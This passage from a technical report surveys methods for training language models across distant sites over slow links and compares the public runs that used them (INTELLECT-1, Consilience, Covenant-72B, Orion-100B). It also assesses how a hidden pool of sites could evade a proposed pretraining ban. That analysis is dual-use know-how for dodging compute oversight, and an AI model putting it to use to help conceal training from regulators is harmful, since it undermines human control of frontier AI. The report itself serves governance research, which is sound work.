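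Another experiment trained a model with 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens while simulating a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed once a year on average. The decoupled system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a form of data parallelism that can shrink and continue when chips fail. The resulting models had almost identical average text scores, 69.8 and 69.7. The failures were artificial, the real hardware numbered in the thousands of chips, and the largest model in the paper had 9 billion parameters. Still, with this design a pool could lose a site and continue training, although it would remain dependent on the syncer.

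### Sending only the largest changes

The start-up Nous Research instead kept the exchange at every step but made the messages tiny. Quesnelle, Rolnick and colleagues announced its DisTrO methods in August 2024 and claimed that they cut communication by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. A later project description, which Ecosyste.ms' *DisTrO* reproduces, puts the factor at 1,000 to 10,000 and names a method called DeMo as the original idea behind DisTrO.

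Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, start from the observation that the data replicas exchange is highly redundant. Each replica keeps its own momentum and sends only the most significant parts of it:

1. The replica adds its new gradient g to its momentum: m ← βm + g.
2. It cuts m into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and applies a cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns. JPEG image compression uses the same transform.
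3. It selects the k largest components in each block and sends only those.
4. It subtracts what it has sent from its own momentum: m ← m − cq, where q is the sent part, converted back into ordinary numbers, and c is a fraction between 0 and 1.
5. The replicas combine the components from all of them, reverse the transform and update their weights.

Anything a replica leaves out stays in m. If later gradients point the same way, that component grows until it is large enough to send. Without the subtraction in step 4 (c = 0), the replicas kept selecting the same components and the model learned less well. Setting c to 0.2 worked better than subtracting everything.

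For a model with about 300 million parameters, DeMo reduced the data each chip sent per step from 637 megabytes to 7.5, a factor of 85, without lowering scores on three benchmarks. For a model with 1 billion parameters and a more cautious setting, the data fell from 2,417 megabytes to 55, a factor of 44. More aggressive settings reduced the data by a factor of over 600, with some loss of accuracy. These reductions are large but well short of the first claims for DisTrO. Sending 55 megabytes over a 60 Mbps link would still take about 7 seconds at every step.

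An obvious next move is to send DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients in the same selective way. The Streaming DiLoCo team tried this and found that dropping values hurt the model. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, offer an explanation. DiLoCo's outer momentum preserves the directions of the few large values that get through, and these then dominate later updates. Their own method, SparseLoCo, drops the outer momentum and gives each replica a buffer for whatever it has not yet sent. This technique is known as error feedback. After H inner steps, replica i calculates

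eᵢ ← βeᵢ + dᵢ

qᵢ = Q(top-k(eᵢ))

eᵢ ← eᵢ − qᵢ

where eᵢ is the buffer, dᵢ the pseudo-gradient and β (usually 0.95) the rate at which old leftovers fade. Top-k keeps the k largest values in each block of 4,096 and sets the rest to zero. Q rounds the survivors to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits. Each replica sends qᵢ, and all of them apply the average:

w ← w − α × (1/R) Σ qᵢ

Because the leftovers accumulate from round to round, the buffer does much of what the missing momentum would do. Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a model with 512 million parameters, using eight replicas and 10 billion tokens. The totals in the last column are calculated from their message sizes and counts.

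| Method | Final loss | Size of each message | Number of messages | Total per replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 2.69 | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | about 2,500 GB |
| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
| DeMo | 2.83 | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |

SparseLoCo almost matched ordinary training while sending about 900 times less data. Sending randomly chosen values instead of the largest ones raised its loss substantially, from 2.70 to 2.98. Rounding the values to 2 bits did no measurable harm, but rounding them to 1 bit ruined the model. At 2 billion parameters with 16 replicas, SparseLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo shrank, with losses of 2.36 and 2.37, and ordinary training did better than both at 2.34. At that size, SparseLoCo's main advantage over DiLoCo is that it sends far less data for a model of the same quality.

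### How the compression adds up

Covenant AI used SparseLoCo for its 72-billion-parameter model, and Lidin and colleagues give the settings. From each block of 4,096 values, a replica sends the 64 largest. The receiver has to know where in the block each value belongs, and since 4,096 is 2¹², a position takes 12 bits. With 2 bits for the value itself, that makes 14:

64 × 14 = 896 bits per block

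896 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

32 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 146

Each message is therefore about 146 times smaller than one with a 32-bit number for every parameter. Most of the remaining data specifies positions. In theory, a more efficient code could cut the 12 bits per position to about 7.4 and raise the overall compression factor to nearly 220, but Lidin and colleagues found that such codes took too much processing to be worthwhile.

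Covenant AI's replicas exchanged compressed messages every 30 steps. Together, the compression and the less frequent exchanges meant that each replica sent about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent a full 32-bit gradient at every step.

In ordinary data parallelism, machines can add gradients together along the way, so the amount of data each one receives does not grow much with the number of replicas. SparseLoCo's replicas, however, usually select different positions, and in Covenant AI's run each participant downloaded the others' messages separately. Under this arrangement, a site in a 20-replica run receives 19 messages for each one it sends.

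For a run the size of DeepSeek v3 that has to finish in two months, the naive method needs about 2 terabits per second. With Covenant AI's settings and 20 replicas, each site would receive 19 messages of about 147 gigabits every 11 minutes, which takes roughly 4 gigabits per second. A business can buy such a connection, but a household usually can't. The calculation assumes these settings still produce a good model at that size, which nobody has tested.

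### Splitting one model between sites

DiLoCo, DeMo and SparseLoCo are forms of data parallelism, so every site has to hold a full copy of the model. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) notes that this shuts out individuals who have no large cluster. Even Covenant AI, which let anyone join, expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Pipeline parallelism removes the need for each site to hold the whole model.

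*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023), an early system of this kind, appeared ten months before DiLoCo. It was designed for training on cheap cloud machines that can become unavailable at any moment. In a fixed pipeline, one lost machine blocks all the others. SWARM instead assigns several machines to each group of layers and builds a temporary pipeline for each micro-batch. A scheduling program sends the micro-batch to a machine that holds the first layers, then to one that holds the next, and favours faster machines. If a machine fails, the program chooses another with the same layers. Every few minutes, machines from groups with too little work can move to groups with too much, after downloading the current weights from machines in the new group. Machines with the same layers average their gradients before each weight update.

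SWARM sends activations as 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves their size. Ryabinin and colleagues used it to train a model for about four weeks on 400 unreliable cloud machines, each with one modest chip. The model had 1 billion parameters but used each layer's weights 16 times, so it required as much computation as an ordinary model with 13 billion. Per training step, it learned at a similar rate to a copy trained by ordinary data parallelism on 128 much stronger chips.

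Halving the traffic helps little on a household link, and activations are harder to compress further than gradients. When SparseLoCo leaves something out of a pseudo-gradient, the replica can send it in a later round. But the next layer needs an activation immediately, and any error in it passes through all the remaining layers. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers if the weights and activations are large enough. In the paper's experiments, training failed when the usual compression methods were applied at a target of 100-fold compression.

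Their own solution, which Pluralis Research first published under the name Protocol Models, changes the model so that its activations are easy to compress. In their test models, the activation for one token is a list of 4,096 numbers. The method forces the part that the layers calculate to vary in only 40 directions, the same ones for every layer. Together these directions form a subspace, much as two directions define a flat sheet in a room. A machine can then send 40 numbers per token:

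z = (x − p − t)U

The receiving machine recovers the original:

x = zUᵀ + p + t

Here x is the activation, p is a list of numbers that marks the token's position in the text, and t is a fixed list of numbers for the token itself. The receiver already has p and t. U is a table with 4,096 rows and 40 columns that describes the chosen directions, Uᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and z is the compressed activation. The same compression applies to the gradients that travel backwards through the pipeline.

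The recovery is exact only because certain weights cannot leave the subspace, a restriction that ordinary models don't have. Ramasinghe and colleagues modified AdamW to enforce it, and they adjust the subspace about every 500 steps. They justify the restriction by showing that the same weights tend to settle into few directions during ordinary training. In a test with 640 million parameters and 12 billion tokens, the restricted model reached a perplexity of 12.53 and the ordinary one 12.61, so the restriction did no visible harm at that size.

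In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 64 chips in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia. No two neighbouring stages of the pipeline were in the same region, and the links between regions ran at 60 to 350 megabits per second. With compression, training was as fast as in a single region with links of at least 16 gigabits per second. Without compression, it was 13 times slower.

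Macrocosmos, another company in the field, wanted the same saving without a special optimiser. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) places a small network on each side of the link. An encoder turns the 4,096 numbers into 32, and a decoder expands them again. Both learn with the rest of the model. Earlier, similar attempts had trained badly. Language models have shortcuts that carry activations past each layer unchanged, and compressing these tends to make training unstable. ResBM keeps an unbroken shortcut for the 32 dimensions that cross the link.

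Sending 32 numbers instead of 4,096 is a 128-fold reduction. In a model with 2 billion parameters and eight stages, this compression cut the traffic per step from 112 mebibytes (MiB) to under 1 MiB. The compressed model processed 7,837 tokens per second over 80 Mbps links. The uncompressed model processed 609 tokens per second over the same links and 7,530 over 10 Gbps links.

The effect on quality is less clear. After 26 billion tokens, the compressed model had a perplexity of 21.77 and the uncompressed one 21.75, which Aboudib and colleagues present as no loss of quality. However, they trained the compressed model with Muon, a newer optimiser, and the uncompressed one with AdamW. Their tests show that Muon also speeds up learning in uncompressed models, so it may have hidden some of the damage from compression. In the speed test, where both models used AdamW, the compressed one had a worse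 loss after 12 hours (4.05 against 3.86).

These experiments suggest that large reductions in communication are possible with a split model too, at least up to 8 billion parameters, which Kryś and colleagues had left as an open question. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) goes further, calling decentralised pipeline training "well established" and citing a public run that used the subspace method. A month earlier, Aboudib and colleagues had called pipeline parallelism the main challenge. Their more cautious description fits the evidence better, because nobody has reported a pipeline run over slow links at near frontier size.

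### Why larger models suffer less

Larger models are better suited to pipelines because calculation grows faster than communication. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the "square-cube law" and explain it with a simple pipeline in which each stage multiplies two n × n tables of numbers. The multiplication takes about n³ operations, but each stage sends only n² numbers to the next. Doubling n means eight times as much calculation but four times as much traffic, so the link has twice as long to deliver each number.

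Real language models behave similarly. For each token, most of the calculation in a layer grows with the square of the layer's width, while the activation grows only in proportion to the width. Ryabinin and colleagues measured how much of the time chips were busy when connected by 500 Mbps links without compression. With layers as narrow as those in BERT, a small language model from 2018, chips were busy 18% of the time. This rose to 32% at a width of 4,096 and 82% at 12,288, the width of GPT-3.

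Delay weakens the effect but does not eliminate it. With a round trip of 100 milliseconds, typical of sites on different continents, compute utilisation fell to 60% for the GPT-3-sized layers and to 3% for the smallest. Compression does not shorten this delay, because even a small message takes time to travel between continents.

In ordinary data parallelism, if a replica processes the same number of tokens per step, doubling the number of parameters doubles both the computation and the gradient it has to send. A larger model therefore doesn't automatically lower the ratio of communication to computation. Larger models can still benefit from Streaming DiLoCo's overlap of communication with computation if their steps take longer, because a fragment then has more time to arrive. For a site with few chips, however, the main obstacle to data parallelism may be memory, and a larger model needs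 more of it.

### The methods compared

| Method | What a site sends | How often | What each site must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | The full pseudo-gradient | Every H steps, 500 in the original experiment | A full replica, a copy of the shared weights and the outer momentum |
| Streaming DiLoCo | One fragment of the pseudo-gradient, at 4 bits per value | Each fragment every 30 to 100 steps, in turn | The same as DiLoCo, but most of the extra data can wait in cheaper memory |
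| Decoupled DiLoCo | One fragment of its weights, plus counts of steps and tokens | Each fragment about every 24 steps, without waiting for all sites | A full replica; the syncer holds the shared weights and the outer momentum |
| DisTrO/DeMo | The largest components of the momentum | Every step | A full replica |
| SparseLoCo | The largest values of the pseudo-gradient plus leftovers, at 2 bits each and with their positions | Every H steps, 30 in Covenant AI's run | A full replica and a buffer for unsent values |
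| SWARM | Activations and their gradients at 8 bits per value, plus weight gradients for its own layers | Activations for every micro-batch, weight gradients once per update | Only its own layers |
| Protocol Models | 40 numbers per token instead of 4,096, in each direction | Every micro-batch | Its own layers, the shared subspace and a fixed table of tokens |
| ResBM | 32 numbers per token instead of 4,096, in each direction | Every micro-batch | Its own layers and a small encoder, decoder or both |

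## What training runs over the internet have produced

Since late 2024, several groups have used these methods to pretrain models with 10 billion parameters or more across sites that are physically far apart, mostly over the public internet. The models range from one about as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B to one that did no better than guessing on a standard test.

### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on 1 trillion tokens in six weeks, from 10 October to 22 November 2024. The pool grew from 4 servers to 14, each with eight H100s, for a peak of 112 chips (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, 2024). Thirty contributors supplied the servers, which were spread across up to eight data centres in North America, Europe and Asia. The maximum speeds of the links between them ranged from 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second.

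The servers used DiLoCo and exchanged 8-bit pseudo-gradients after every 100 inner steps. Those steps took 38 minutes. When all the servers were in the United States, the median exchange took 103 seconds and compute utilisation was 95.7%. Adding servers in Europe raised the median to 382 seconds, and adding Asia raised it to 469 seconds, which lowered utilisation to 83%. Some worldwide exchanges took about twice as long as the median, and the mean for all worldwide exchanges was roughly 10 minutes, which would put utilisation at 79%.

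Keeping the pool together took a lot of work. Fast links sometimes slowed suddenly for no apparent reason, so a background program kept measuring them and changed the order in which the servers passed data around a ring. New servers joined every few days, and the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while the new server copied the model. When 4 of 12 servers dropped out at once, the team returned to a saved copy of the model because training had become less stable. The utilisation figures exclude all these pauses. A hidden pool would have to expect such sudden losses, since the discovery of one site could lead to others.

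INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. Meta's Llama 7B, a smaller model from 2023 trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1%, and Llama 13B scored 46.9%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3%, below both Llama models. Prime Intellect used roughly 40% more compute than Meta used for Llama 7B and got a model of similar quality. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison does not show how much dispersal affected quality.

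A chat version of INTELLECT-1 scored 49.9% on MMLU. Prime Intellect and its partners produced it after the dispersed run had ended, training it partly on the predictions of Llama 3.1 405B. Some of its improvement over the base model therefore comes from a model that Meta trained in a large cluster. INTELLECT-2 started from an already trained model, so it adds no evidence about pretraining.

### Consilience, a larger run with a worse result

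Nous Research used DisTrO to train a model with 15 billion parameters and then moved on to Consilience, which has 40 billion. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint of Consilience, a copy saved during training, that had processed 1.2 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training to that point took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly five times as much as INTELLECT-1's run.

The Consilience checkpoint scored 24.2% on MMLU, slightly worse than guessing. INTELLECT-1 beat it on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues used, and so did Llama 2 7B, which is less than a fifth of Consilience's size. Consilience had still learned something about how physical objects behave. It scored 76.1% on PIQA, which tests everyday knowledge of this kind, close to INTELLECT-1's 77.4%.

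The poor result has several possible causes. DeMo, the method Nous Research used, may work less well at this size than it did in models with 1 billion parameters. The training text included FineWeb-2, a multilingual collection, whereas the tests are in English. The project was also still under way, and developers often save their best data for the end of training. The scores alone cannot separate these causes, and they come from a competitor, although anyone can download the checkpoint and repeat the tests.

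The total FLOP of a dispersed run is a poor guide to how capable the resulting model will be. A developer with enough chips for 3 × 10²³ FLOP might produce a model like Consilience.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI's run trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than any earlier run over the internet. Each round combined the work of at most 20 participants, with an average of 16.9, and each participant had at least eight B200 GPUs. At least 70 participants took part at some point.

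Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computation for 30 inner steps, followed by an average of 70 seconds of communication, which gives a compute utilisation of 94.5%. These settings imply that the run took about 80 days. Each participant processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or 11.8 million tokens per round, so an average of 16.9 participants would need about 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes to get through the main training data.

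Based on the same numbers, the 94.5% compute utilisation figure appears to overstate how fully the chips were used. A participant needed about 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to process 11.8 million tokens. Eight B200s at their rated speed could perform more than four times as many in 20 minutes, so they ran at about 24% of that speed, compared with 36 to 41% for INTELLECT-1's chips. Covenant AI fixed the length of the computing period, so a participant that finished early presumably had to wait for the rest of it to pass, and compute utilisation counts that waiting as time spent computing.

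Participants earned rewards, which gave them a reason to cheat, so Covenant AI checked contributions with a system called Gauntlet. For a sample of participants in each round, Gauntlet measures how much each participant's update reduces the model's error on two small sets of text, one assigned to that participant and one not. An update that helps more with the unassigned text suggests that the participant copied someone else's work, and it gets a negative score. Gauntlet then picks the contributors for the round, and the system rescales their updates so that an unusually large one cannot dominate.

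An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and about three in ten submissions went unused. Some of this surplus was deliberate, so that a replacement was ready whenever someone left. An organisation that owned all its sites would not need to guard against cheats. Covenant AI also relied on some central services. Participants exchanged updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, and a validator decided whose work counted.

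The staff had to adjust the training schedule during the run. They held the inner learning rate steady for 13,500 steps because fewer people than expected took part and the run needed more time. Later, when progress stalled, they cut the outer step size to about two-thirds of its previous value.

Lidin and colleagues compared the result with two models trained in ordinary clusters, Llama 2 70B and the open-source project LLM360's K2. The scores are percentages of correct answers when the prompt contains no worked examples, which is why INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is lower here than in Prime Intellect's own test.

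| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion) | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| PIQA | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
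| Approximate FLOP | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |

Covenant-72B was trained with a little over half as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and scored higher than it on two tests and lower on five. Compared with K2, which was trained with about 15% more compute than Covenant-72B, it scored higher on three tests and lower on four.

These comparisons are uncontrolled, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, because the models differ in data, number of tokens and training recipe. Most of Covenant AI's text came from DCLM, a filtered web dataset released in 2024, a year after Llama 2. The run ended with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, about a quarter of it instructions, and this phase improved scores on the harder tests. Lidin and colleagues suspect that differences in data and recipe explain why their model trailed on some tests. If so, better data could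 equally explain its lead on MMLU. To find out, someone would have to train the same model on the same data in one data centre, at roughly the cost of the original run.

Still, the scores are strong enough to show that a dispersed run can produce a sound model with 72 billion parameters, though not how much better the model would have been if it had been trained at one site.

### How fast were Covenant-72B's links?

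Lidin and colleagues describe the connections as "commodity internet" and give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Many households have such a connection. However, these speeds are hard to reconcile with 70 seconds of communication per round. The following calculation is not in their paper, but it uses their settings of about 0.219 bits per parameter and up to 20 contributors:

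Size of one update: 72 billion × 0.219 bits ≈ 15.8 billion bits, or about 2 gigabytes

Upload: 15.8 billion bits ÷ 110 million bits per second ≈ 143 seconds

Download of 19 other updates: 19 × 15.8 billion bits ÷ 500 million bits per second ≈ 600 seconds

At the stated speeds, the upload alone would take twice as long as the whole communication phase, and the full exchange would take about 12 minutes. Participants could not have started the upload early, because an update does not exist until the inner steps finish.

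The most likely explanation is that the real links were faster. Lidin and colleagues present the two speeds as an assumed limit rather than a measurement, and servers with eight B200s are usually in data centres with good connections. To download 19 updates in 70 seconds, a participant would need more than 4 gigabits per second, even if uploading took no time.

Another possible explanation is that the links were eight times faster than stated, either because the limits applied separately to each of a participant's eight chips or because the figures were really in megabytes. The upload would then take 18 seconds and the downloads 75. With the average number of contributors, the total would be about 80 seconds, close to the reported time. The same factor would help explain the communication time in an experiment that Lidin and colleagues cite for comparison, in which 15 participants trained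 a model with 8 billion parameters. They give the same link speeds and a communication time of 12 seconds, but with Covenant AI's compression, the upload alone would take 16 seconds at the stated speed. Nothing in the paper confirms either version of this explanation.

INTELLECT-1's figures are more credible. In a ring exchange among 14 servers, each server sends about 19 gigabytes, nearly twice the size of the compressed message. Sending that much in 469 seconds requires about 320 megabits per second, which is plausible for links that carried at most 500.

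Covenant AI could have trained the same model over slower links, but with 12 minutes of communication per round, compute utilisation would have fallen to about 62% and the run would have taken about 120 days instead of 80. That delay might be acceptable for a pool of hidden sites, but the drop in utilisation means that Covenant-72B is not good evidence that training over household connections can reach 94.5% utilisation.

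### Orion-100B

Macrocosmos, the company behind ResBM, wanted to train a 100-billion-parameter model on single chips that could each hold only a small part of it. Its first public attempt at pipeline training, in June 2025, had a target of 15 billion parameters and was open to anyone. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the system failed almost immediately because of overload and deliberate attacks. The company went back to a 1.5-billion-parameter model and ran more than 700 experiments before scaling up again in spring 2026.

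For Orion-100B, Macrocosmos rented 48 A100s, a chip two generations older than the B200, in five US data centres. It divided the model into 16 pipeline stages with one chip each and ran three replicas. Median connection speeds were 856 megabits per second for uploads and 1,322 for downloads. ResBM shrank the activations passed between stages from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. Because Macrocosmos supplied all the chips itself, its run is more like a pool under one owner than Covenant AI's is.

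The system alternated between 100 minutes of training and 22 minutes of synchronising the replicas, for a compute utilisation of 81.8%. During the training periods it ran about 65% as fast as Cruz would expect from the same chips in one place. Together, these losses meant it did a little over half the work of a single-site run. Cruz expects utilisation to rise to 97.8%, with no loss of quality, if the replicas synchronise a tenth as often. Tests of DiLoCo support such long intervals, but the Orion-100B run did not use them.

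Macrocosmos stopped the Orion-100B run after about two days to save money. By then the model had processed 1.1 billion tokens, using about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the compute used for INTELLECT-1. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 2 trillion tokens for a model of this size. At the run's speed of 9,000 tokens per second, that would take about seven years, or closer to nine including synchronisation periods.

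The run shows that a split model of 100 billion parameters can be trained over the internet for two days. Cruz reports that the error fell steadily and the replicas stayed consistent, but gives no benchmark results. A model trained on so little text would probably not score well anyway. The run was also too short to reveal problems that emerge late in training, like the stall in Covenant AI's run.

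Cruz also makes an economic case. Sixteen A100s, enough for one replica of Orion-100B, rent for about $20 an hour, compared with about $50 for the eight B200s that Covenant AI required. This lowers the cost of joining, especially since one person can supply a single chip for $1.25 an hour. But each unit of computation costs more on the A100s, which at their rated speeds have about 28% of the B200s' computing power for 40% of the price. Macrocosmos hopes to reduce costs by using older, idle and interruptible hardware, which it has not yet tried at this scale.

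### Company tests between data centres

Google used data parallelism to train Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* In a test over a greater distance, Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. With roughly 1,500 chips at each site, the system ran at over 96% of its speed in a single data centre. Distance alone is evidently not a serious obstacle, but these sites were large, and the result does not carry over to small sites with ordinary connections.

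Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo comes closer to that case. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, a speed that existing connections between data centres can usually provide. The model had eight replicas: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest.

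The replicas trained about as fast as they did together in one data centre, because each exchange fitted into the time of a single training step. Douillard says ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 20 times slower. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls this comparison somewhat contrived, since a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance. That caveat matters less for a hidden pool, which might not be able to reserve it.

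Douillard's announcement also shows almost equal benchmark averages, 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for data parallelism. These scores belong to versions of Google's Gemma 4, while the 12-billion-parameter model trained across four regions had a different design. The scores appear to come from the simulated-failure experiments with 5 billion parameters. Google published only speeds for the 12-billion-parameter run, so the evidence that the method preserves quality and the evidence that it works over long distances come from separate experiments.

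### The runs compared

The table gives Covenant-72B's link speeds and utilisation as Lidin and colleagues state them. A dash means that no figure is available for comparison.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Chips and sites | Links | Compute utilisation | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s in up to 8 data centres | 500 Mbps to 4 Gbps | 83% worldwide, 96% within the US | 32.7% |
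| Consilience checkpoint (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – | – | – | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 contributors per round with at least 8 B200s each | 500 Mbps down, 110 Mbps up | 94.5% | 67.1% |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s in 5 data centres | Median 1,322 Mbps down, 856 Mbps up | 81.8% | – |
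| Google's test (2026) | 12 billion | – | – | 8 replicas in 4 US regions | 2 to 5 Gbps | Similar speed to one data centre | – |

Among the runs in the table with a known size, Covenant-72B used the most compute, about one two-thousandth of the amount reported for GPT-6 Astra. Orion-100B has more parameters, but its run used about 700 times less compute than Covenant-72B's. Google's model would have needed to train on 6.6 trillion tokens to match Covenant-72B in compute.

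The run was also fairly cheap. At Cruz's price of $50 an hour for eight B200s, 80 days with an average of 24.4 active participants would cost a little over $2 million. The run was just under half the size at which MIRI's proposed ban on pretraining would begin.

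## How much computing is lost by spreading it out

Researchers have compared dispersed and ordinary training of the same model only at sizes far below Covenant-72B's, mostly with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

Compute goes to waste in two ways. Chips can stand idle, or they can work all the time and improve the model less per FLOP. The two losses multiply:

efficiency penalty = f ÷ u

Spreading a training run across many sites can increase the FLOP needed to produce an equally good model and reduce the share of time the chips spend on useful work. If a dispersed run needs 1.25 times as much FLOP as a single-site run, and its chips spend 83% as much of their time on useful work, as in INTELLECT-1's worldwide pool, it takes 1.5 times as much chip time (1.25 ÷ 0.83).

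### Waiting and failures

Waiting for communication is the easiest loss to measure. The runs described above mostly kept their chips calculating for 80 to 96% of the time, so waiting added 4 to 25% to the chip time they needed. *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) describes an earlier test by Prime Intellect with a loss in the same range. The test trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters at sites in Canada, Finland and two US states, over links of 127 to 935 megabits per second. The sites worked alone for 67.5 minutes and then took about 5 minutes to exchange results, so the exchanges took 6.9% of the time. The fastest site also lost time waiting for the others to finish.

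A developer can reduce waiting by exchanging results less often, but the replicas then drift further apart and the model gets worse. The developer therefore partly controls idle time, and a run with high utilisation may have produced a worse model than it would have with more frequent exchanges.

Failures matter most in very large runs. Among the 1.2 million chips that Google simulated in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, one fails every 26 seconds. If each failure stops the whole run, the chips do useful work only 27% of the time, compared with 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners. Ordinary training that continues without the failed chips reaches 58%, so the gap is partly due to the weak baseline.

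A hidden pool would have far fewer chips. At the same failure rate per chip, 10,000 chips would have one failure every 53 minutes. A pool's bigger problem is losing whole sites to power cuts, broken connections or discovery, which Google's model of individual chip failures does not cover. If each site is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, a pool of 8 sites would have all of them available at once 92% of the time, but a pool of 100 only 37%. A large pool would need a training method that can continue when sites are missing.

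### The cost of up to eight replicas

The most careful study of how quality depends on the number of replicas is Google's *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, by Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025). They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using ordinary data parallelism and DiLoCo with 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas, and searched for the best learning rates and batch size in each case. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The replicas synchronised every 30 steps and divided each batch equally, so eight replicas together did as much computation as one.

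Charles and colleagues then used the trends from these runs to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they trained with up to four replicas. The table shows how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below that of ordinary training.

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Compute factor for 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | −0.1% | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% | 1.90 |
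| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.42 |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25 |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – | – |

The last column is a conversion of the loss gap into compute. In ordinary training, Charles and colleagues found that loss fell roughly in proportion to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter, the compute is 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so

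f = (DiLoCo's loss ÷ ordinary loss)^(2 ÷ 0.0953)

The exponent is about 21, so a 1% difference in loss corresponds to a 23% difference in compute.

For a given number of replicas, the gap narrows as models grow. With four replicas, it fell from 2.0% at 35 million parameters to 0.3% at 2.4 billion, then stayed at about 0.3% up to 10 billion. Charles and colleagues did not tune the settings for the largest models directly, which may be why the improvement stopped, so it is unclear from their results whether the gap keeps shrinking beyond 2.4 billion parameters.

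Surprisingly, DiLoCo with a single replica beat ordinary training at every model size. This version saves no communication. The replica trains normally for 30 steps, then the outer optimiser pushes the weights further in the direction of the total change, using momentum from earlier rounds. Charles and colleagues attribute the gain to this infrequent use of momentum. It probably helps because random errors from individual batches partly cancel over 30 steps, while consistent changes add up. The single-replica version also handled large batches much better than ordinary training did.

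A developer with one large site can also use an outer optimiser, so a single replica with one is the fairer baseline. Against that baseline, the factor for eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters rises from 1.25 to about 1.35.

Jaghouar and colleagues found that the amount of computing lost also depends on the length of the run. In their replication of DiLoCo with a 150-million-parameter model, eight replicas that synchronised every 500 steps ended at a perplexity of 13.73, against 13.68 for data parallelism with the same compute. But the replicas needed all 88,000 steps to get that close. After 44,000 steps, eight replicas were clearly worse than data parallelism, and four would have been more efficient. Extra replicas did not speed up early training as extra chips do in data parallelism. Jaghouar and colleagues concluded that DiLoCo worked well with two or four replicas and that going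 beyond eight would require more efficient methods.

Google's results with eight learners support this. After 26 billion tokens, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 54.4 on text benchmarks, compared with 55.1 for one trained with data parallelism. After 1.3 trillion tokens, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 64.9 and data parallelism 64.5. Models with 5 and 9 billion parameters trained with eight learners also matched data parallelism on benchmarks. A developer who trains for long enough may therefore lose little by using eight learners.

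### Why replicas learn less from the same text

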